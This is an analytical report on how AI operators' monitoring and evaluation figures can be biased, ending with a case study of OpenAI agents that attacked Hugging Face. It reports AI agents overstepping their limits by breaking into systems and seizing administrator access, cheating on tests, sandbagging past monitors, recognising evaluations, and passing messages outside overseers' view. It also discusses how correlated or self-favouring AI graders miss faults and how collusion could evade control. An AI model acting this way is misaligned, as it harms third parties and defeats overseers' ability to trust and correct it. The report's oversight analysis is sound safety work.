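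GovAI asks companies to publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human, and the share of those that the human escalates. An outsider could then multiply these shares to estimate how likely an attack is to be noticed. For example, hypothetical shares of 90%, 40% and 80% would give about 29%. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, so GovAI also wants them to be realistic.

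GovAI's remaining request is for the time between an attack and its detection, and here too an operator can pick a flattering number. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. An operator could truthfully report such an incident as "detected within 15 minutes", even though the agent had nearly three hours to act.

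### What counts as an incident

After a person reviews a session, the company must decide how to classify it. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and that none had triggered the highest severity level. OpenAI reserves this level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, which roughly means consistently pursuing a hidden aim. An agent that carelessly deleted a hospital's backup would presumably not qualify. The absence of sessions at this level is therefore reassuring about scheming, provided the monitor can recognise it, but is little evidence about carelessness.

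A company's definitions can bias monitoring data against its own systems. About 1,000 conversations with OpenAI's agents triggered moderate alerts, but many of these came from OpenAI staff provoking bad behaviour to test the system, so the count makes the agents look worse than they were.

The choice of definition can change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The measurement was difficult because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested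 with the same agent software.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

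METR published all three figures and does not consider any of them a robust measurement. An operator free to publish only one would be tempted to pick whichever suited its audience, such as 270 hours to sell the model or 11 hours to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous.

### Which period and which models

A statement about "last quarter" leaves out anything that happened the day after the quarter ended. It may also leave out an agent that Calder calls a pilot, or an incident that Calder is still investigating. These omissions don't matter much if the operator fixed the scope in advance and states it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March, so readers know that it isn't evidence about April.

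A change of scope halfway through is more worrying, because the person who makes it may already know what the answer would be. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through an assessment of the company, which METR published in November 2026. There may have been a good reason, but the change left readers without an independent figure.

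Deciding which version of a model to test is also a choice of scope. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research suggesting that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, either because the model stops writing out the relevant reasoning or because it learns to phrase it innocently. A developer that examined only the finished model could then honestly report seeing no signs of scheming.

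Outside testers may also have too little time to find much. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed this. Without that disclosure, a reader might have taken a short list of findings as a sign that the model was safe.

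When the data come from people, the operator chooses whom to ask and what to ask them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

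### How many runs, and which one the operator reports

AI agents don't behave identically each time, so their test scores vary by chance. Suppose Calder's agent completes 70% of a set of test tasks on average, and the score has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 percentage points. Calder runs the test ten times without changing anything and publishes the best score.

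If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 7% chance of scoring 73% or more, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten runs score below 73% is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so Calder has about an even chance of getting at least one score of 73% or more. On average, the best of ten equally good runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average, so Calder can expect to publish about 73% for an agent whose true average is 70%.

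The gain from reporting only the best run grows more slowly with each added run. The best of two runs lies about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, the best of twenty about 1.9 and the best of fifty about 2.2. An operator can therefore get much of the benefit from a few unreported repeats. Likewise, when runs measure the rate of bad behaviour, the lowest of ten measured rates lies about 1.5 standard deviations below the true rate.

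In 2025 there was a public dispute over selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many unreleased variants there privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

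To see how much luck could contribute to a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena, as the leaderboard's organisers now call themselves, replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals and so differed only by statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

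The organisers had a better case on the size of the effect. The researchers' paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrank to zero as new votes came in. Arena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good. Users do benefit if one variant really is better and the company releases it.

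LMArena (2025), the same organisation under an earlier name, has since changed the rules. Under the policy it published in September 2025, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. This corrects well for luck, because the new votes played no part in the company's choice of variant. The organisation now also keeps a public list of retired models. But private results still go only to the company, so the public cannot see how many variants did worse. Operators' incident figures get no such new votes, so if Calder reports its best run, the luck stays in the figure until somebody repeats the test.

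An operator can also repeat a test under different settings. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new model on unfamiliar puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

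With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". On the Standard harness, it reached only 62.7% at maximum effort. The 99.9% score came from the best of six effort settings, but choosing the best one hardly matters here because all six scored at least 96.7%.

OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and the press then repeated it next to a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage, pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness alone, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

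OpenAI can reasonably argue that the Standard harness understates its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with its maker's own tools. It will label and publish both scores from now on. A customer who will use OpenAI's tools may reasonably care more about the higher score.

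### Redactions

Most of the choices above leave no trace in the published report. Readers can at least see a marked redaction, though they can't tell whether the missing text matters. METR had seen the redacted passages when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It considered what kind of content Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether anything removed was material to METR's own disagreements with the report. Anthropic made four of its five redactions to protect intellectual property, and METR thought those four were appropriately labelled.

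The number of redactions is a poor measure of their importance. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was redacted. Readers of such an assessment can't check the conclusion themselves and have to trust the assessor, which may be reasonable. METR's Frontier Risk Report handles this well by stating that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

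Companies can also leave out an unwelcome passage without marking the gap. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for what reports include or exclude.

### When the system recognises the test

An operator could make every choice above honestly and still collect misleading data if its model, like Volkswagen's cars, behaves better when it detects a test. If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, detects half of its tests, and never misbehaves in those, the tests will show a rate of 5%.

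Recent measurements suggest the problem is real but don't establish how large it is. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who examined OpenAI's model o3 at several points during training meant to improve its abilities. The share of cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be facing an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, since it could do so without writing it down, but recognising a test doesn't prove that it changed its behaviour.

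Newer models show similar signs. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could, when prompted, deliberately underperform on tests in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch this. This finding doesn't show how often Astra would do so unprompted. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

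These findings make some of the best-looking results hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, which was modelled on an attack that had been in the news for weeks. OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the result, so outsiders have little evidence for deciding between the two explanations.

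METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a longer-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety.

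The table assumes that the operator wants its system to look safe. The signs in the last column can all have innocent causes, so they justify asking the operator about them but do not prove that anything is wrong.

| Choice | Direction of bias | Sign that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity to log | Too few incidents, if the unlogged work is riskier | A coverage figure for one platform only, or no mention of tests and subagents |
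| How long to keep logs | Too few incidents, especially slow-surfacing ones | Full transcripts exist only for the end of the period, or only for flagged sessions |
| What the monitor looks for, and its threshold | Too few flags | Flags drop suddenly after a change to the monitor, while the agents' work stays the same |
| Which flags reach a human | Too few confirmed cases | The operator gives the monitor's catch rate but not the share of attacks that people saw |
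| What counts as an incident | Usually too few; including staff tests can make it too many | "No serious incidents" without a definition, or a definition that changed since the last report |
| Which period and models to cover | Leaves out bad weeks or bad models | Unusual dates, a scope that shrank midway, or no mention of models in internal use |
| How many runs to make, and which to report | Results look too good | One score with no average or number of runs, or a comparison across different settings |
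| What to redact | Hides unfavourable evidence | No reason given, and no statement from an outsider who saw the original |
| Using tests that the model can recognise | Too little bad behaviour | Problems in real use that never appeared in tests, or reasoning that mentions being tested |

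## When the grader and the graded system share a model

Suppose Calder, under pressure from the hospital, hires an outside firm to judge last quarter's records. The firm has no stake in the answer, and Calder hands over everything it kept. The firm's staff cannot read it all, so they use an AI model to review it, the same model that runs Calder's agents. If that model classifies a cleaning script that deletes a backup as harmless, the same error will lead the agent to run the script and the reviewer to pass the transcript.

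A large developer produces so much monitoring data that an assessor has little choice but to use AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that its monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would take about 17,000 people working full time. Dykstra points out that audits and sign-offs evolved to match the pace of human work, and that the system under assessment may now perform part of the analysis. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

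### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Let p_A be the chance that one reviewer misses a fault and p_B the chance that a second one does. The first reviewer can be the agent itself, which has a chance to notice its own mistake before it reports. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a standard formula to AI audits:

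P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

The first term is the chance that independent reviewers both miss the fault, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the results are:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about 50% |
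| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most to the hospital, which needs the second reviewer only for the faults the first one missed. A firm could truthfully advertise a grader that catches 90% of all faults, even though it might catch only half of the ones the first reviewer missed.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one would expect. The effective number of independent graders among n graders is

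n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This formula comes from survey sampling, where ten answers from one household carry less information than ten from strangers. At a correlation of 0.44, nine graders are equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more graders can never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain the limit with a model from reliability engineering, in which some faults defeat every reviewer that shares a component. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, up to 4.6% of all faults could escape a panel of any size. The exact figure can't be calculated from the correlation alone. At the upper bound, these faults would make up 46% of each reviewer's misses. Under IEC 61508, an engineering safety standard, the expected share is roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronics that engineers have deliberately made diverse.

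### Nine AI judges with about two votes

The figure of 0.44 comes from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine AI judges, models that people use to grade text. The nine came from seven families of related models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

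The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli's simulation of nine equally accurate but independent judges reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

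Two other sets of language problems gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. A test in which the models picked the better of two answers gave 1.99, with a correlation of 0.44. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, but the reliable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

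Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The bigger doubt is whether the result carries over to audits, because sorting sentences is very different from looking for misconduct in a long transcript. Kohli expects that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review. Several of the models are also much less capable than today's best. An assessor can conclude from the study that different brands are poor evidence of independence, but should not treat 0.44 as a measured value for audits.

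### Models that favour their own work

A grader can also notice a fault and judge it too kindly. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that AI judges tend to prefer their own answers. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Attribution Bias* that Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to the preference. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since a model gives higher scores to text it can easily predict. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers began to correct for quality in 2025. Spiliopoulou and colleagues still found that models favoured answers from their own model family.

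*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily differences in answer quality can distort measurements of a judge's bias. In 9,312 trials, judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from the same four families. No model graded its own answers, so any favoritism was toward a related model. Qwen's answers were the best of the four, which made the Qwen judge look strongly biased at first when it preferred them. To separate bias from quality, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers in this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

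The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for blind human ratings, although the two raters agreed on only two-thirds of the answers. The result is also limited to older open models judging ordinary chat answers. In the same experiment, the judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places, so an assessor who uses AI to compare two answers should run every comparison in both orders.

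Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied something closer to monitoring. They asked ten models to rate the same action when it appeared in a new conversation as material from a user and when it appeared as the model's own earlier output. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own output. In a test on software repairs, a working repair received a higher rating than a failing one about 99% of the time when the model rated repairs in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it rated each repair in the same response in which it wrote it. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

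The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and weak or absent when another model or a person had produced it. Telling a model that it had written the action did not by itself cause the bias. A developer that tests its monitor only on prepared examples can therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge the work of the developer's own agent.

The study is also fairly good news for anyone who has to use the same model as grader, because starting a new conversation is easy and removes much of this leniency. But a new conversation doesn't help with faults that the model can't recognise in any conversation. Hidden instructions are an obvious danger. If a planted comment fooled Calder's agent, the grader will read the same comment in the transcript and may be fooled too.

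### Anthropic's index of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that Anthropic based the measurement on internal records, including Slack messages.

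Anthropic notes in its post that its own models made the ratings. Claude models therefore judged how much credit Claude deserved, using records that Anthropic selected. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

It isn't clear which way this would bias the figure, because the experiments on favouritism asked which answer was better or whether an action was safe, not who led a piece of work. If the rating model overstates Claude's part by a constant amount, it would have done so in February too, so that cannot explain the rise. But the bias could grow if Claude now writes more of the summaries and messages that the rating model reads. Anthropic could test this by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's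 ratings, and publishing how often their ratings matched the model's.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When evidence is this open to interpretation, a slight bias in the grader could determine the result.

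### Choosing the grading model

The usual remedy is to use a model from another vendor as the grader. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), an early version of the idea, replaced one large judge with three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Kohli, such panels did better than single large judges on six datasets. In Kohli's own panel, however, the best member matched or beat the full panel every time, because the majority vote combined its judgments with those of weaker judges that made the same mistakes.

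Using another vendor's model as the grader should remove favouritism towards a related model, but it only slightly reduces the tendency of both models to miss the same faults. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. If each model misses 10% of faults, switching to another developer's model lowers the share that both miss from 4.9% to 4.5%. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most similar of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

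Those same-developer pairs were different models, though, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version. Two copies of one model probably have much more in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of their misses have a shared cause, in which case a copy would catch only about 10% of the faults the first missed. By the same calculation, a model from another vendor would catch about 51%. Nobody has measured the 90% figure, but it seems reasonable when the reviewer also has the same instructions and tools as the agent.

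An assessor has to weigh correlation against accuracy. Suppose Calder's agent fails to notice 10% of its faults, and the assessor can choose among three graders:

| Grader | Faults it misses alone | Correlation with the agent | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's model | 10% | 0.89 | 9.0% |
| A different model from the same vendor | 10% | 0.44 | 5.0% |
| A weaker model from another vendor | 20% | 0.39 | 6.7% |

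The weaker outsider is better than the copy despite missing twice as many faults, but worse than the agent's more accurate relative. So an assessor should avoid using the graded model itself, even if the alternative is considerably less accurate. Among other models, the grader's accuracy should matter more than who made it. The assessor could replace these invented figures with real ones by giving the agent's model and each candidate the same transcripts with known faults, then counting the faults each misses alone and the faults both miss.

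Deliberate collusion needs a different remedy. A model with hidden aims might recognise a copy of itself and cover for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that research on controlling untrusted AI has addressed this by using a weaker but trusted model as the monitor, or by rewording the agent's output before the monitor reads it, which should disrupt any hidden signals. A weaker monitor will understand less of what a capable agent did, so using one may increase honest mistakes.

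If an open model is good enough for the job, an assessor that runs it on its own machines also avoids sending the hospital's patient files to another vendor.

### Fixed checks and human readers

Some questions do not need a model. A short program can compare the list of backups before and after each cleaning job and raise an alarm if one is missing. The program shares no training data with the agent, and nothing written in a transcript can change its result. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an AI agent that matches a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. In their example, a program with fixed rules reliably catches a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. They do not expect the same certainty for hidden instructions in a supplier's note, which can take endless forms.

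A fixed check can still fail along with the agent if both depend on the same faulty source. If Calder's program read only the command log, it would miss a deletion inside a script, which the log did not record. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the person who wrote the check and the person who configured the agent may have misunderstood the requirement in the same way. A check also covers only what its author thought of, so a program that monitors backups will not detect an agent emailing patient files to a stranger.

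People can look for problems that nobody specified in advance. But the few flagged transcripts that reach Anthropic's human reviewers cannot show how many others the automated system wrongly discards, because that system chose them. To estimate that number, people need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI grader cleared, preferably without knowing its verdict.

Suppose the grader cleared 100,000 transcripts, and people read a random 3,000 of them and find no problems. If one in a thousand cleared transcripts had a problem, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The assessor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, although nearly 100 bad transcripts could remain. At ten minutes each, the reading would take one person about three months. That is practical for a serious audit and gives a useful upper limit on how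 common failures are, but the sample would probably miss a single disastrous run.

The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise a problem when they see one. People tire, and they may not follow what a skilled agent did in a long technical session, but they seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models.

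### Faults that are hard for everyone

One objection to all these remedies is that reviewers with nothing in common still miss the same hard cases. The classic evidence comes from software engineering, where, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions of a program that people had written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Engineers had hoped that such failures would be rare, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one.

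Later theory, by Eckhardt and Lee and then by Littlewood and Miller, explains how this can happen without any shared code. Suppose 10% of faults are hard and each reviewer has a 55% chance of missing any one of them, while the other 90% are easy and each reviewer misses only 5%. Overall, a reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two reviewers who share no components and don't influence each other would both miss 30.25% of the hard faults and 0.25% of the easy ones, or about 3.3% of all faults. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only 1%. The correlation between their misses is 0.25.

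The objection is right that an assessor cannot bring the correlation down to zero, but the choice of grader still matters. In these examples, replacing a copy of the agent's model with a reviewer that has nothing in common with it still cuts escaped faults from 9% to about 3%. Kohli also tested how much of the models' correlation came from difficulty, by shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans accounts for only a small part of it. Some items are probably hard for current AI models in general but much easier for people, and on those, adding a human reader or a fixed check helps more than adding a tenth model.

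Other faults are hard to catch because the evidence is missing. The log showed only that a script ran, so no second reviewer, human or model, could have used it to find Calder's deleted backup.

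## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026

Only Calder recorded what its agents did. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, in July 2026, Hugging Face's own servers recorded the attack whether or not OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI later let three outside investigators read its agents' transcripts. The case therefore tests both what an operator notices in its own records and what outsiders can establish from data the operator supplies.

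The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a code as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

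### Who found out first

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own detection system flagged the attack, and its staff used AI to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. They could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know which model the agents ran on.

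OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data were safe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July about unusual activity on the company's research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI also reports that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

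OpenAI had held relevant records for weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI had therefore captured much of the evidence, and its failure was mostly in analysing and interpreting it.

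Hugging Face's logs helped because OpenAI could not change them and because Hugging Face, as the victim, had every reason to read them closely. But the logs did not identify the attacker, and it took both companies' records to settle who was responsible. The logs also covered only what reached Hugging Face's systems. The agents gained full control of at least one of its machines, so they could have altered any records kept there, even though OpenAI could not.

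OpenAI might have worked out its role without help, since its own staff found the stolen credentials. But by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so keeping quiet would have been very risky for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI considered it. Still, an outside record makes an operator less likely to report favourably after a real problem, because it knows that others can contradict it.

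The public depends on OpenAI's own account of what the agents did inside the company, because no outside victim kept a second set of logs of those events. On 19 July the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

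### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in all.

The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a fair one, given the impossible tasks, but it is the only one whose answer could put some of the blame on someone outside OpenAI.

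OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that agents first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts METR read support the end date. METR did not check the start date, and virtually every transcript it read was from 7 July or later.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. This seems a minor conflict of interest, because the investigators used the credits for the investigation itself. Their dependence on OpenAI was more practical, because OpenAI limited how many tokens (short pieces of text) they could process per minute. It had raised that limit from 40 million to 400 million by the last visit, and without the increase they could not have analysed the data in the time they had.

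The investigators could interview staff and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes a gap. OpenAI commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

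The agreement left out a good deal:

- the agents' use of message boards during training, which began in May
- the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether agents used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
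- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach went
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs

METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Because the two documents were published on the same day, readers could easily assume that one confirms the other.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently said that a thorough investigation would need several things, including staff interviews, complete transcripts, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts for one week, but they did not get the main model or the training data. METR had also said that a full investigation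 could take months, and that a narrower one, which is roughly what it then carried out, could establish basic facts sooner.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, and about 200 more when the investigators asked for them. OpenAI later explained that it had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. Such a search is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but a poor way to learn what else the agents were doing, because it looks for behaviour the searcher already knows about.

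The investigators could measure how much was missing because they also had a copy of the message board. They took 100 random messages, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

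On 3 August, before that result, METR had sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data and said it was also willing to publish without the additional data if it could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. In its next draft, on 7 August, METR stated that the transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the finding and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. METR says the third visit was meant to address the limitations it had noted. Being able to publish those limitations seems to have given METR some leverage, even though OpenAI controlled the data.

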